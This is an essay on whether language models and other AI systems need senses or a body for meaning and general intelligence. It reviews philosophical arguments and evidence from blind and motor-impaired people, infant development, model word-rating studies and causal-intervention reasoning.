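Harnad's answer starts from the senses. When we look at horses, we form internal copies of the shapes they cast on our retinas, and we can tell two horses apart by comparing these copies. To recognise something as a horse, we also have to pick out the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" gets its meaning from its connection to those features. Once a learner has a stock of such words, they can learn others from definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a single sentence. So even on Harnad's account, only a basic vocabulary needs direct contact with the senses.

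He was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols, and he thought neural networks might be good at learning the sensory features. Language models are neural networks, but they learn from text, so they seem to be in the same position as the learner with the dictionary. The comparison isn't exact, because a dictionary gives each word a definition or two, whereas a language model's training text shows the word used in countless stories, recipes, quarrels and accident reports. A reader can learn something about ice from the way people use "ice" and "slip" together. Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn from such patterns.

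### The octopus test

Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

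The octopus handles small talk well. When the woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can congratulate her, because it has seen how people respond to good news. But when an angry bear comes at her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot work out what she should do, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller draw two independent conclusions. One follows almost directly from their definition of meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains the language but not the intention, so a system that gets only text never gets both sides of the relation.

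Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect words to the world. The bear example no longer works as that test, since today's assistants give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas the models have read a great deal about bears. But anyone who makes this reply should name in advance a test that text-trained systems will fail, because otherwise no success could count against the prediction.

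The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. This definition fits a network just after pretraining, but not the assistants people use, which have been trained further. When a program the model wrote is run during that further training and fails, the model gets information about what code does, not just how people write it. Ma and Narayanan, who think a digital environment can supply grounding, would probably count this as a form of grounding.

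### Thinkers with no senses

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduced the case against language models to a short argument:

1. Language models cannot sense.
2. Genuine thought requires the ability to sense.

Therefore language models do not genuinely think.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as sensing. Seeing a sunset involves input from outside, a rich experience and a picture-like representation in the mind. If input alone is enough, a model's text input counts as sensing and the premise is false. If sensing requires experience or picture-like representation, the premise may well be true. Chalmers lets any one of the three count, which makes it as easy as possible to defend the claim he most wants to refute, that thought requires sensing.

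He takes that claim to mean that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. A person who has lost her senses is therefore not a counterexample, but a non-human thinker could be. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the claim for people and rejected it for angels. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he felt nothing. He held that the man would still be sure of his own existence. The floating man is an imperfect counterexample, though, because he would be able to see if someone uncovered his eyes.

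Chalmers therefore describes a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. He knows of no human example. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, could touch, taste and smell, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks a person born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think, so the most relevant pure thinker is an imaginary machine. It might start by judging that one and one make two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

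We can imagine a pure thinker, a machine that thinks but has no senses, without any obvious contradiction. Chalmers argues that such a machine is therefore possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't. He looks for a reason in theories that say thought depends on sensory experience, the surroundings, tools or the body. Each theory has a weak version, in which some thoughts depend on these things, and a strong version, in which all thoughts do. The weak versions are plausible, since the concept *red* may well consist partly of visual representations. But only the strong versions rule out a pure thinker, and their defenders have to explain how the concept *two* depends on seeing or moving.

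Future research might still show that all human thinking relies on a hidden process that needs senses. Someone could then say that the machine is only "schminking", Chalmers's word for something that passes for thinking but lacks the hidden process. He replies that schminking would be about as good as thinking. This reply is enough for anyone who wants to know what machines can do, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether thinking or schminking produced it.

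Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would miss a good deal. It could not fully grasp the concepts *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could think about space mathematically but might lack our ordinary concept of it, and it could not look at an object and think "that one". It probably couldn't even think about water or Barack Obama, because doing so seems to require some causal connection with them. It could still think about itself, logic, causes and abstract structure. For example, it could suppose that the world contains three quantities related by a certain law, without knowing what the quantities were.

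A pure thinker could think about much more if it could exchange text with people. It could think about Obama, for example, because their use of his name goes back to the man himself. But its grasp of red would still be like that of Mary, who in a thought experiment knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

This is a good answer to the argument that language models cannot think because they have no senses. It is a weaker answer to the embodiment requirement, because a machine that only proved theorems would not have general intelligence. Chalmers also doesn't explain how a pure thinker would acquire its concepts, since it starts out already fully formed, like Avicenna's man. A system that has to learn might still need senses, or at least indirect access to what they provide. Chalmers himself says that text about the senses gives language models some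 indirect sensory grounding.

### What people born blind know

Nobody can raise a child without any senses to test whether thinking needs them, but researchers can study people who have never had sight. *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* (National Eye Institute, 2021) reports that the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues found nearly the opposite of the common intuition that a blind person could memorise the fact that marigolds are yellow but would never understand colour in any depth. Bedny traces this intuition to John Locke.

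*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to describe, so blind people should have done well on it if they knew about animals mainly from other people's descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that the blind participants had inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that bats are mammals and can fly can infer that they have fur and wings.

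Others doubted that poor colour knowledge shows that blind people rely on inference. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (2019) that ordinary language is a poor guide to the typical colours of animals. Colours are easy to describe, but few speakers mention that an elephant is grey. A blind listener could therefore rely heavily on what other people say and still get the colours wrong. Writers seldom mention such colours either, but language models learn from so much text that they can usually name the colours of common objects.

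The second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), found that people born blind often disagreed about the usual colours of things like strawberries and stop signs. The researchers then described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb, and asked how likely another object of the same kind was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same pattern of answers. Both groups considered whether the object was natural or manufactured, and whether its colour mattered to what it was for. The blind participants had the understanding of colour that Locke thought was out of their reach, even though they lacked some of the facts he thought they could memorise.

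People can evidently learn a good deal about colour without seeing it. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old named Kelli who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. Blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early in life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

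Other gaps are more practical. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted people in the animal study knew that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In earlier work by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them.

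Sighted people may understand colour words partly by reusing their visual system, since these words activate visual areas of the brain. According to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, such activity might be necessary for understanding, useful but not necessary, or neither. People born blind can make the inferences Kim and colleagues tested, so the activity isn't necessary for those, though it may still help sighted people.

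All of this is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't need sight, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need any senses, because people born blind can hear, touch, smell and move. They can learn the shape of a cat by stroking one. Colour is the best case for comparison with a language model because no other sense detects it, so almost everything blind people know about it must come from language and reasoning. Even so, they have had a lifetime of contact with coloured objects.

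### How models rate words

Researchers can use language models to test what a learner can get from text without any senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two large surveys of people. Seven of the scales measured qualities not directly tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including interoception, the sensing of one's own body. Five more covered movements of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head. A flower, for example, should score high for smell and low for torso movement.

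Xu and colleagues measured how well pairs of people agreed with each other on a scale, and how well a model agreed with individual people. They counted the model as matching people on that scale if they found no evidence that its agreement with people was lower than the agreement between people.

| Model | Training data | Other scales matched (of 7) | Senses matched (of 6) | Movements matched (of 5) |
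|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement, compared with 22,730 for each of the other scales. Comparisons with so few people can miss a real difference, which makes the test lenient. The models still did far worse on senses and movement, so the decline is probably real.

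Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models arranged words in relation to each other as people do. Pasta and roses both smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. Each word becomes a list of its ratings, and the distance between words *a* and *b* is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_k (r_{a,k} - r_{b,k})^2}$$

where $r_{a,k}$ is the rating of word *a* on scale *k*. The researchers calculated this distance for every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's. They then measured how far the two sets of distances fell in the same order, from 1 for an identical order to 0 for no relation. On this measure, the two GPT models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the other scales, but much worse on movement. Google's two models did badly on both.

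All six matches on senses and movement came from GPT-4. On vision, touch, and the hands and arms, it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues suspect that training on images helped, because GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, though only 26 per cent in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. But the two GPT models differ in much more than images, and OpenAI has not published the details of their training. Xu and colleagues also mention that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so images may not explain GPT-4's improvement.

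The GPT models date from 2023, so the exact counts are weak evidence about current systems. The wording of the questions matters more. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced each thing, the models kept answering that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it instead. This tests what a model knows about human experience, and a blind person could do well on the same test of colour.

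A later experiment makes low scores of this kind look much less permanent. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words, without any new images, sounds or robot data. On their evaluation words, the similarity between how the model and people arranged words by sense and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Before the training, the model rated the word "shouter" about the same on every scale. Afterwards, it rated the word high for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

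The improvement carried over to cases the model wasn't trained on. A version trained only on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's similarity to people on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. But a version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings hardly improved at rating words.

GPT-4o-mini could already process images, but before the training, its ratings of how visual English words are had a correlation of -0.08 with people's ratings, which is no better than chance. It became good at the task without seeing any more images. Perhaps it had already learned the relevant facts from text and only needed practice with the rating scale, or it may have picked up a general rule for guessing such ratings. The question-and-answer training did not carry over, which suggests that at least part of the gain was skill at this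 particular task. Either way, the low initial score was poor evidence that the model lacked something only senses could provide. The ratings did come from people with bodies, though, so they too are a kind of secondhand sensory information.

### What comes to mind

A rating scale specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) avoided this by asking 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For art, someone might mention a painting, a favourite concert, a feeling of awe or the idea of creativity. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and associations with other words. The researchers then compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each noun. The results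 hardly changed when people checked the sorting for three of the models.

The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models gave more associations with other words than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even when different companies had built them. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, produced nearly the same result, with correlations of at most 0.33 between models and people, against 0.91 between groups of people.

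When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings instead, the gap nearly closed. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion, social life and other matters, and the best model scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. So the models had much of the information, but when they answered freely, they didn't use it the way people do.

In free answers, the gap between the models and the human ceiling overstates the difference between a model and an ordinary person. The ceiling measures agreement between groups of people after their answers are averaged, and one person who listed four properties per word would probably score well below 0.97. Each model's score is also an average, over ten runs, but that is more like interviewing one person ten times than interviewing ten people. But averaging cannot explain why so many different models lean towards word associations.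 Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards predicting words from other words, which is a plausible explanation.

### Human-like concepts and good reasoning

Results like these are evidence about whether a language model's concepts resemble a person's, though people often treat them as evidence about whether the model understands the world. Whether the model can reason well with its concepts is a separate question, which none of these three studies tested.

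The results of Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that a model can reason well without having the same things come to mind as people do. Larger and more capable models gave better ratings, but their free answers were no closer to people's. If good reasoning depended on this similarity, the stronger models should have come closer. The people born blind provide similar evidence, since they disagreed about the colour of a strawberry but reasoned about the colours of new objects just as sighted people did. Conversely, Wu and colleagues made a small model's ratings much more like people's, but nobody would expect this to make it better at mending a bicycle.

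Chalmers cites GPT-4 as evidence about reasoning. OpenAI tested versions with and without images on standard exams, and their scores were usually equal or very close. He also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text arranged colours and spatial directions much as models with images did. He argues that a powerful enough text model should do as well as a model with vision on questions in words if both had exactly the same information, with every image spelled out as text for the text model.

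This is probably right, but it ignores most of the practical value of senses. Someone has to record the information, and nobody writes down where every cup on a table is as a hand reaches for one. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in words, whereas an animal has to find them for itself, usually quickly. Equal exam scores therefore show that a system can do without senses when people have already gathered the information for it, but not that it could manage where it had to gather the information itself, such as alone in a forest.

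In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), his slides for a debate at New York University, Chalmers thinks language models need senses for some kinds of understanding, but not to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. Performance matters more for the embodiment requirement, because general intelligence is about what a system can learn and do. A text-trained model could be generally intelligent without ever fully grasping *red*, but not if its lack of senses also made it fail at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

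Movement is probably the place to look for such failures, because that is where the models in Xu and colleagues' study were furthest from people. They offer two explanations. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, in which case more descriptions would help. Or knowledge of movement may depend more heavily on having moved. Wu and colleagues' gain from Dutch ratings of the senses slightly favours the first explanation, because the model came closer to people on movement without moving. But 0.35 is still a low score, and rating how much a word involves the legs is very different from knowing how to walk.

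## Whether thinking needs movement

Movement might matter to thinking in three ways. An infant may have to move to learn to perceive its surroundings properly. An adult's brain may use the areas that control movement to understand words and other people's actions. Any learner, with or without a body, may have to act on its environment to find out what causes what. The evidence for each claim is separate, and only the last obviously applies to machines.

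### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that supporters of embodied theories still cite. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day over several weeks. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small box on the opposite arm, where it could not walk, and the carousel carried it along whenever its partner moved. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the one in the harness saw the view change because of its own steps.

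Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one side and a deep drop below the other. The active kittens climbed down onto the shallow side. The passive kittens chose as if they couldn't tell the two sides apart, and they didn't put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. After two days of running around in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the same tests. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to move itself to learn to guide its behaviour by sight.

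One objection was that the passive kittens could see well but had become reluctant to move. In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague answered it by covering one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while the carousel carried it. Each kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected that passive kittens did worse because they paid less attention to their surroundings. In 1988 they showed toy cars racing on a track to some kittens that couldn't walk around. These kittens learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with nothing interesting to look at did not. The experiment with one eye at a time doesn't rule out this explanation,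 because a kitten may also have paid less attention while it was being carried.

If Walk was right, walking helps mainly because it makes an animal look at where it is going. A machine may not need that help, because a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights in response to every image it receives, including images an animal would ignore.

### Crawling and the fear of heights

Experiments on human infants show more clearly what movement contributes. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013), mothers consistently report that babies who have just learned to crawl will go straight over the edge of a bed unless someone stops them, but that they avoid drops two to four weeks later. The same change appears on the visual cliff, where new crawlers cross the deep side to reach their mothers and more experienced crawlers refuse.

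These babies can see the drop long before they fear it. A six-month-old who cannot yet crawl stretches out its arms to meet the surface when someone lowers it towards the shallow side. It doesn't do this over the deep side, but it shows no alarm there either. Falls don't explain why babies later become afraid, since those who have fallen more often are hardly any more careful.

Bennett Bertenthal and Joseph Campos proposed that the fear of heights comes from a change in how babies keep their balance. As we move forward, the scene streams past at the edges of our vision, and we use this flow to sense our own movement. A carried baby may face any direction, so it learns little from the flow. A crawling baby usually faces forward and learns to rely on it. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surface is suddenly far away and the flow almost stops, so the baby loses information it has come to depend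 on.

Audun Dahl and his colleagues tested this with babies who could not yet crawl. They had some of them practise driving a motorised cart by pulling a joystick, then lowered all of them onto the visual cliff. The difference in heart rate between the deep and shallow sides was larger in the babies who had driven the cart. These babies also swayed more when the side walls of a small room moved past them. Driving the cart affected their heart rate only to the extent that it had made them more sensitive to the moving walls.

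Because the researchers controlled which babies got the cart, this is much better evidence than comparing early crawlers with late ones. It shows that moving oneself around can cause a change in perception and emotion, even when the baby doesn't use its legs. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* points out that walkers and carts require very little balance, and suggests that they work because the infant controls the movement and has attention to spare for the surroundings.

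Attention may also explain a finding about hidden toys. Babies of eight or nine months often look for a toy where they last found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. In a study that Anderson and colleagues describe, 76 per cent of babies with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker searched in the right place after a three-second delay, compared with 13 per cent of babies of the same age who had never moved around by themselves. But babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't crawl at all. The researchers thought that belly crawling took so much effort that these babies had little attention left for anything else.

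Babies usually become wary of heights through crawling, but some do so before they can move around. Testing whether the same is true of spatial thinking in general requires studying children who never crawl.

### Children who have hardly moved

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles. Children with type 2 can usually sit but never crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews three experiments on such children, aged 20 to 37 months, who had also never driven a motorised wheelchair.

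In one experiment, the researchers hid an object under one of several cups on a tray and turned the tray halfway round before letting the child search. Twelve children with the disease did as well as healthy children of the same age. In another, 14 children with the disease had to work out which of three places an object had moved to while out of sight, and they did better than the healthy children. The last experiment tested French words for spatial relations. The children with the disease understood these words as well as healthy children did and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

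The tray test is weaker evidence than it looks. Anderson and colleagues report a similar experiment with healthy babies of about eight months. Crawling helped when the researchers carried the baby to the other side of the table, but made no difference when they turned the table. A child who has never crawled may therefore be at no disadvantage when a tray turns. The other two experiments don't have this problem.

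Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving oneself around is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning about space. They suggest that children who can't move around on their own make up for it by watching closely and by using language to get adults to move things for them. By directing adults, the children still act on the world indirectly. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also warn that these children's brains may develop differently from those of healthy children, so their success doesn't show that movement is unimportant in ordinary development.

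Without treatment, children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy never sit unaided, and many cannot hold up their heads or speak intelligibly. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 such children aged 3 to 11, none of whom was in a drug trial. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test of choosing the missing piece of a pattern. An examiner pointed to the possible answers one at a time, and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary with the eyes or eyebrows. Their median IQ was 120, compared with 100 for the general population. The ten most severely affected children did as well as the rest. Two of the ten, boys whose weakness had appeared at or soon after birth, scored 120 and 110. Thirteen of the 22 children also took a grammar test, and their median result was average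 for their age.

These scores probably overstate how well children with the disease do in general. The study excluded children who had no reliable way of signalling yes and no, and those with various other medical problems. An examiner who knows the answers may also give hints without meaning to. But even a true median of 100 would be very hard to reconcile with the idea that a child needs to grasp, crawl and fall over to learn to reason.

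A more recent study is less encouraging. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months, who had received one of the new drugs. Their median scores were 85 for cognition and 80 for language, against a norm of 100. Children with better hand control had higher cognitive scores, with a correlation of 0.65, but overall motor strength made no clear difference. Biagi and colleagues think this fits the theory that infants learn to think by handling objects. Other explanations they mention include that hand control and cognition may depend on some of the same brain circuits, or that the disease may affect both.

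The two studies used very different tests. Some of Biagi and colleagues' cognitive tasks require a child to reach for or handle objects, so a child with weak hands can lose points for reasons unrelated to thinking. Zappa and colleagues avoided this problem by letting children answer with a signal. The children they tested were also older, and may have had time to catch up in other ways. Handling objects may speed up early learning, and children who can't do it may learn the same things later. That would fit both sets of results.

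All of these children can move their eyes and signal to someone who responds. A child who had never been able to do either would be a better test of whether thinking needs any movement, but she would have no way to answer questions. The evidence still counts strongly against the need for walking, and fairly strongly against the need for skilled hands.

### Whether understanding uses the motor system

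Researchers have also studied adults, who already have a lifetime of experience with movement. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the action in the sentence. For example, they were quicker to move a hand away from themselves after reading "close the drawer" than after "open the drawer". Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect. It suggested that people understand a sentence about an action partly by preparing to perform that action.

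The effect became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for embodied theories of language, but a later study failed to replicate it. Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, following a preregistered plan, and published the results in 2022. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

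Even a reliable effect would have left the main question open. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, make this point about a similar experiment on vision. After reading that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, people recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. They may have formed a visual image of the bird while reading, or they may have stored the position of its wings in some abstract form, which would speed up recognition just as well. The experiment shows that people have the wing position in mind, but not whether the visual system represents it.

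In brain imaging studies, words for actions often activate areas that control movement, but this activity could result from understanding the word rather than contribute to it. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued for this possibility in 2008. In their theory, concepts are abstract but connected to the sensory and motor systems, so activity spreads from the concepts to those systems. Similarly, a dog trained to salivate at the sound of a bell doesn't need the saliva to recognise the bell. Mahon and Caramazza still gave the motor system a limited role, since they thought a concept cut off from it would be impoverished.

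Researchers can test whether understanding a movement requires motor activity by studying people born without arms, who have never made an arm movement and so cannot understand someone else's by silently copying it. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without typical arms with 27 other people. Both groups recognised arm movements equally well in videos of familiar actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. When the videos showed only a few moving dots at the actor's joints, the people without typical arms had more difficulty recognising arm actions, relative to leg actions, than the other group did.

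This is good evidence that copying a movement helps when the picture is poor but isn't needed otherwise. Other cases support this. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose ability to perform actions declined over three years as the motor areas of his brain wasted away, but who still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. They also mention that when people born without arms watch someone use a hand, the brain areas that control their own mouths and legs become active. These areas cannot be copying the hand movement. More likely, the observer first recognises the action, and the brain then activates the movements he or she would use to do it. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with paralysed faces are good at recognising expressions they have never made.

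A further experiment shows that researchers can easily mistake another process for motor activity. When people say whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the position would be awkward for their own hand. Many researchers took this as proof that people solve the problem by imagining the movement. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who was as fast and accurate as other people and was also slower for awkward positions. According to Ostarek and Bottini, however, people born with one or both hands missing often take about a second longer than others on this task, and one study found that people born without hands had poorer short-term memory for actions.

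Ostarek and Bottini add that these studies rule out only the need for motor activity, since someone without arms may understand reaching by imagining how it looks. A supporter of embodiment can therefore say that understanding always draws on some kind of bodily experience. This claim is hard to refute, but it no longer gives any reason to think a machine with cameras would also need limbs.

### How acting reveals causes

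The argument that a learner must act to discover causes rests on the limits of what anyone can infer from data, so it doesn't depend on facts about brains.

Imagine a sealed box with a red lamp and a green lamp on top. Once a minute for 100 minutes, an observer records whether each lamp is on or off. The observer counts the following combinations.

| | Red on | Red off |
|---|---|---|
| Green on | 40 | 10 |
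| Green off | 10 | 40 |

The lamps are clearly related. The red lamp might control the green one. In that case, red comes on at random half the time, and green then comes on with probability 0.8 if red is on and 0.2 if it is off. Both lamps should be on in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all minutes, which matches the table, and the predictions for the other three cells match too. But green might instead control red, with the same probabilities. This predicts the same numbers in all four cells, so the observer could watch for a million minutes without learning which lamp controls the other.

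Now suppose she opens the box and connects the red lamp to a battery, so that it stays on whatever the rest of the circuit does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *do*(red on) for an action of this kind, to distinguish it from merely seeing that red is on. The two possibilities now give different predictions:

$$P(\text{green on} \mid do(\text{red on})) = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if red controls green} \\ 0.5 & \text{if green controls red} \end{cases}$$

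If red controls green, the green lamp will be on in about 80 of the next 100 minutes. If green controls red, the battery has no effect on green, which will still be on half the time. A hidden timer that controls both lamps would also leave green on half the time, so to tell these last two cases apart, she would have to connect the green lamp to the battery as well and watch the red one.

The example leaves out several things that help in practice. One lamp might always light up a moment before the other, which would be a clue, although a hidden timer could produce the same delay. With three or more quantities, some causal structures produce different patterns in the data. An observer may also already know something about circuits. Observation can therefore reveal some causes, but in many cases no amount of it is enough.

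A learner can learn about causes from interventions that others perform. If someone else connects a battery and writes down what happened, a reader learns as much from the report as the experimenter did. Text is full of such reports, from published drug trials to complaints that a car still wouldn't start with a new battery, so a language model can learn a great deal about causes from them. In a new situation where nobody has done the relevant experiment, the system has to choose an action whose result will distinguish between the possible explanations, and either perform it or ask someone else to.

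### Learning from block towers

If acting is so informative, a model that learns by trial and error might understand the physical world better than one that only sees correct answers. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that is much smaller than the leading systems. They used simulated pictures of towers of two to four coloured cubes, with one cube out of place, and trained separate copies of the model on four tasks:

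- judging whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable
- moving that top block sideways to make the tower more stable
- moving a block that lies on the floor sideways until it is in line with the tower
- moving the floor block both sideways and up, onto the top of the tower.

For each task, one copy learned from 10,000 pictures with the correct answers. Another copy learned from trial and error on the same number of pictures. It gave 16 answers to each picture, and a program scored them. If a move left the tower stable, its score was $20e^{-d^2}$, where *d* is the distance between the block's new position and the best one, so a perfect move earned 20. A move that left the tower unstable never earned more than zero. The training algorithm then compared each score $r_i$ with the other scores for the same picture:

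$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The algorithm made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

The table gives average scores on new pictures, first for the task the model trained on and then for some related tasks. The maximum score is 1 for judging stability and 20 for moving a block.

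| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | Same task | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| Top block sideways | Same task | 19.999 | 20 |
| Floor block sideways | Same task | 19.998 | 20 |
| Floor block sideways and up | Same task | 17.313 | 19.86 |
| Judging stability | Top block sideways | 10.626 | 12.170 |
| Top block sideways | Floor block sideways | -0.152 | -0.256 |
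| Floor block sideways and up | Floor block sideways | 5.396 | 19.316 |

Both kinds of training worked very well on the task itself, but neither gave the model a skill it could reliably use elsewhere. The most striking failure was between the two sideways tasks, which differ mainly in how far the block has to move. A model that was nearly perfect at one scored below zero on the other. In the last row, training by trial and error did much worse than training on correct answers, partly because the model kept giving two numbers when the new task asked for one. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues counted only answers in the right form, its score rose to 12.772, still well below 19.316.

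The models that had learned to judge stability were also right about 60 per cent of the time on 100 photographs of real wooden towers, whichever way they had learned. That was better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but worse than people did. Larger models and a different trial-and-error algorithm didn't change the overall result.

One of the additional experiments gave some support to learning by trial and error. An older version of the model that learned two tasks in turn this way could still do both afterwards, whereas a version that learned from correct answers became much worse at the first task. But the trial-and-error version failed at a third task that combined elements of the other two.

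These results are a setback for the idea that interaction by itself produces an understanding of physics, but they are a much weaker test of what animals do. In the main experiment, the model was never shown what its move did to the tower. It received a number and then a picture of a different tower. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried to correct this by showing the model three pictures in a row and describing the move that led from each to the next, but the model chose only the final move. It learned this task too, but then couldn't do the version with one picture.

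The tasks may also have involved too little physics. In all three moving tasks, the best answer is to line the block up with the middle of the tower, and a model can learn to do that without knowing why towers fall. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect the models learned shortcuts, since a few pixels along the centre line of the picture are enough to tell whether a tower is stable. A child who plays with blocks sees them slide, tip and knock each other over, and no single rule about the middle of the picture would cover all of that. The researchers say interaction might still help with longer sequences of actions or more varied tasks.

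### Experiments on software

Many current language models act on an environment by writing and running programs or operating a web browser. Suppose a website becomes slow at the same times as its server runs out of memory. The shortage may be slowing the site down, or slow requests may be piling up and using the memory. The server's records may not show which it is, just as the counts of red and green lamps didn't. An agent with access to the server can add memory and see whether the site gets faster, without needing limbs. This is an intervention in the same sense as the one with the battery.

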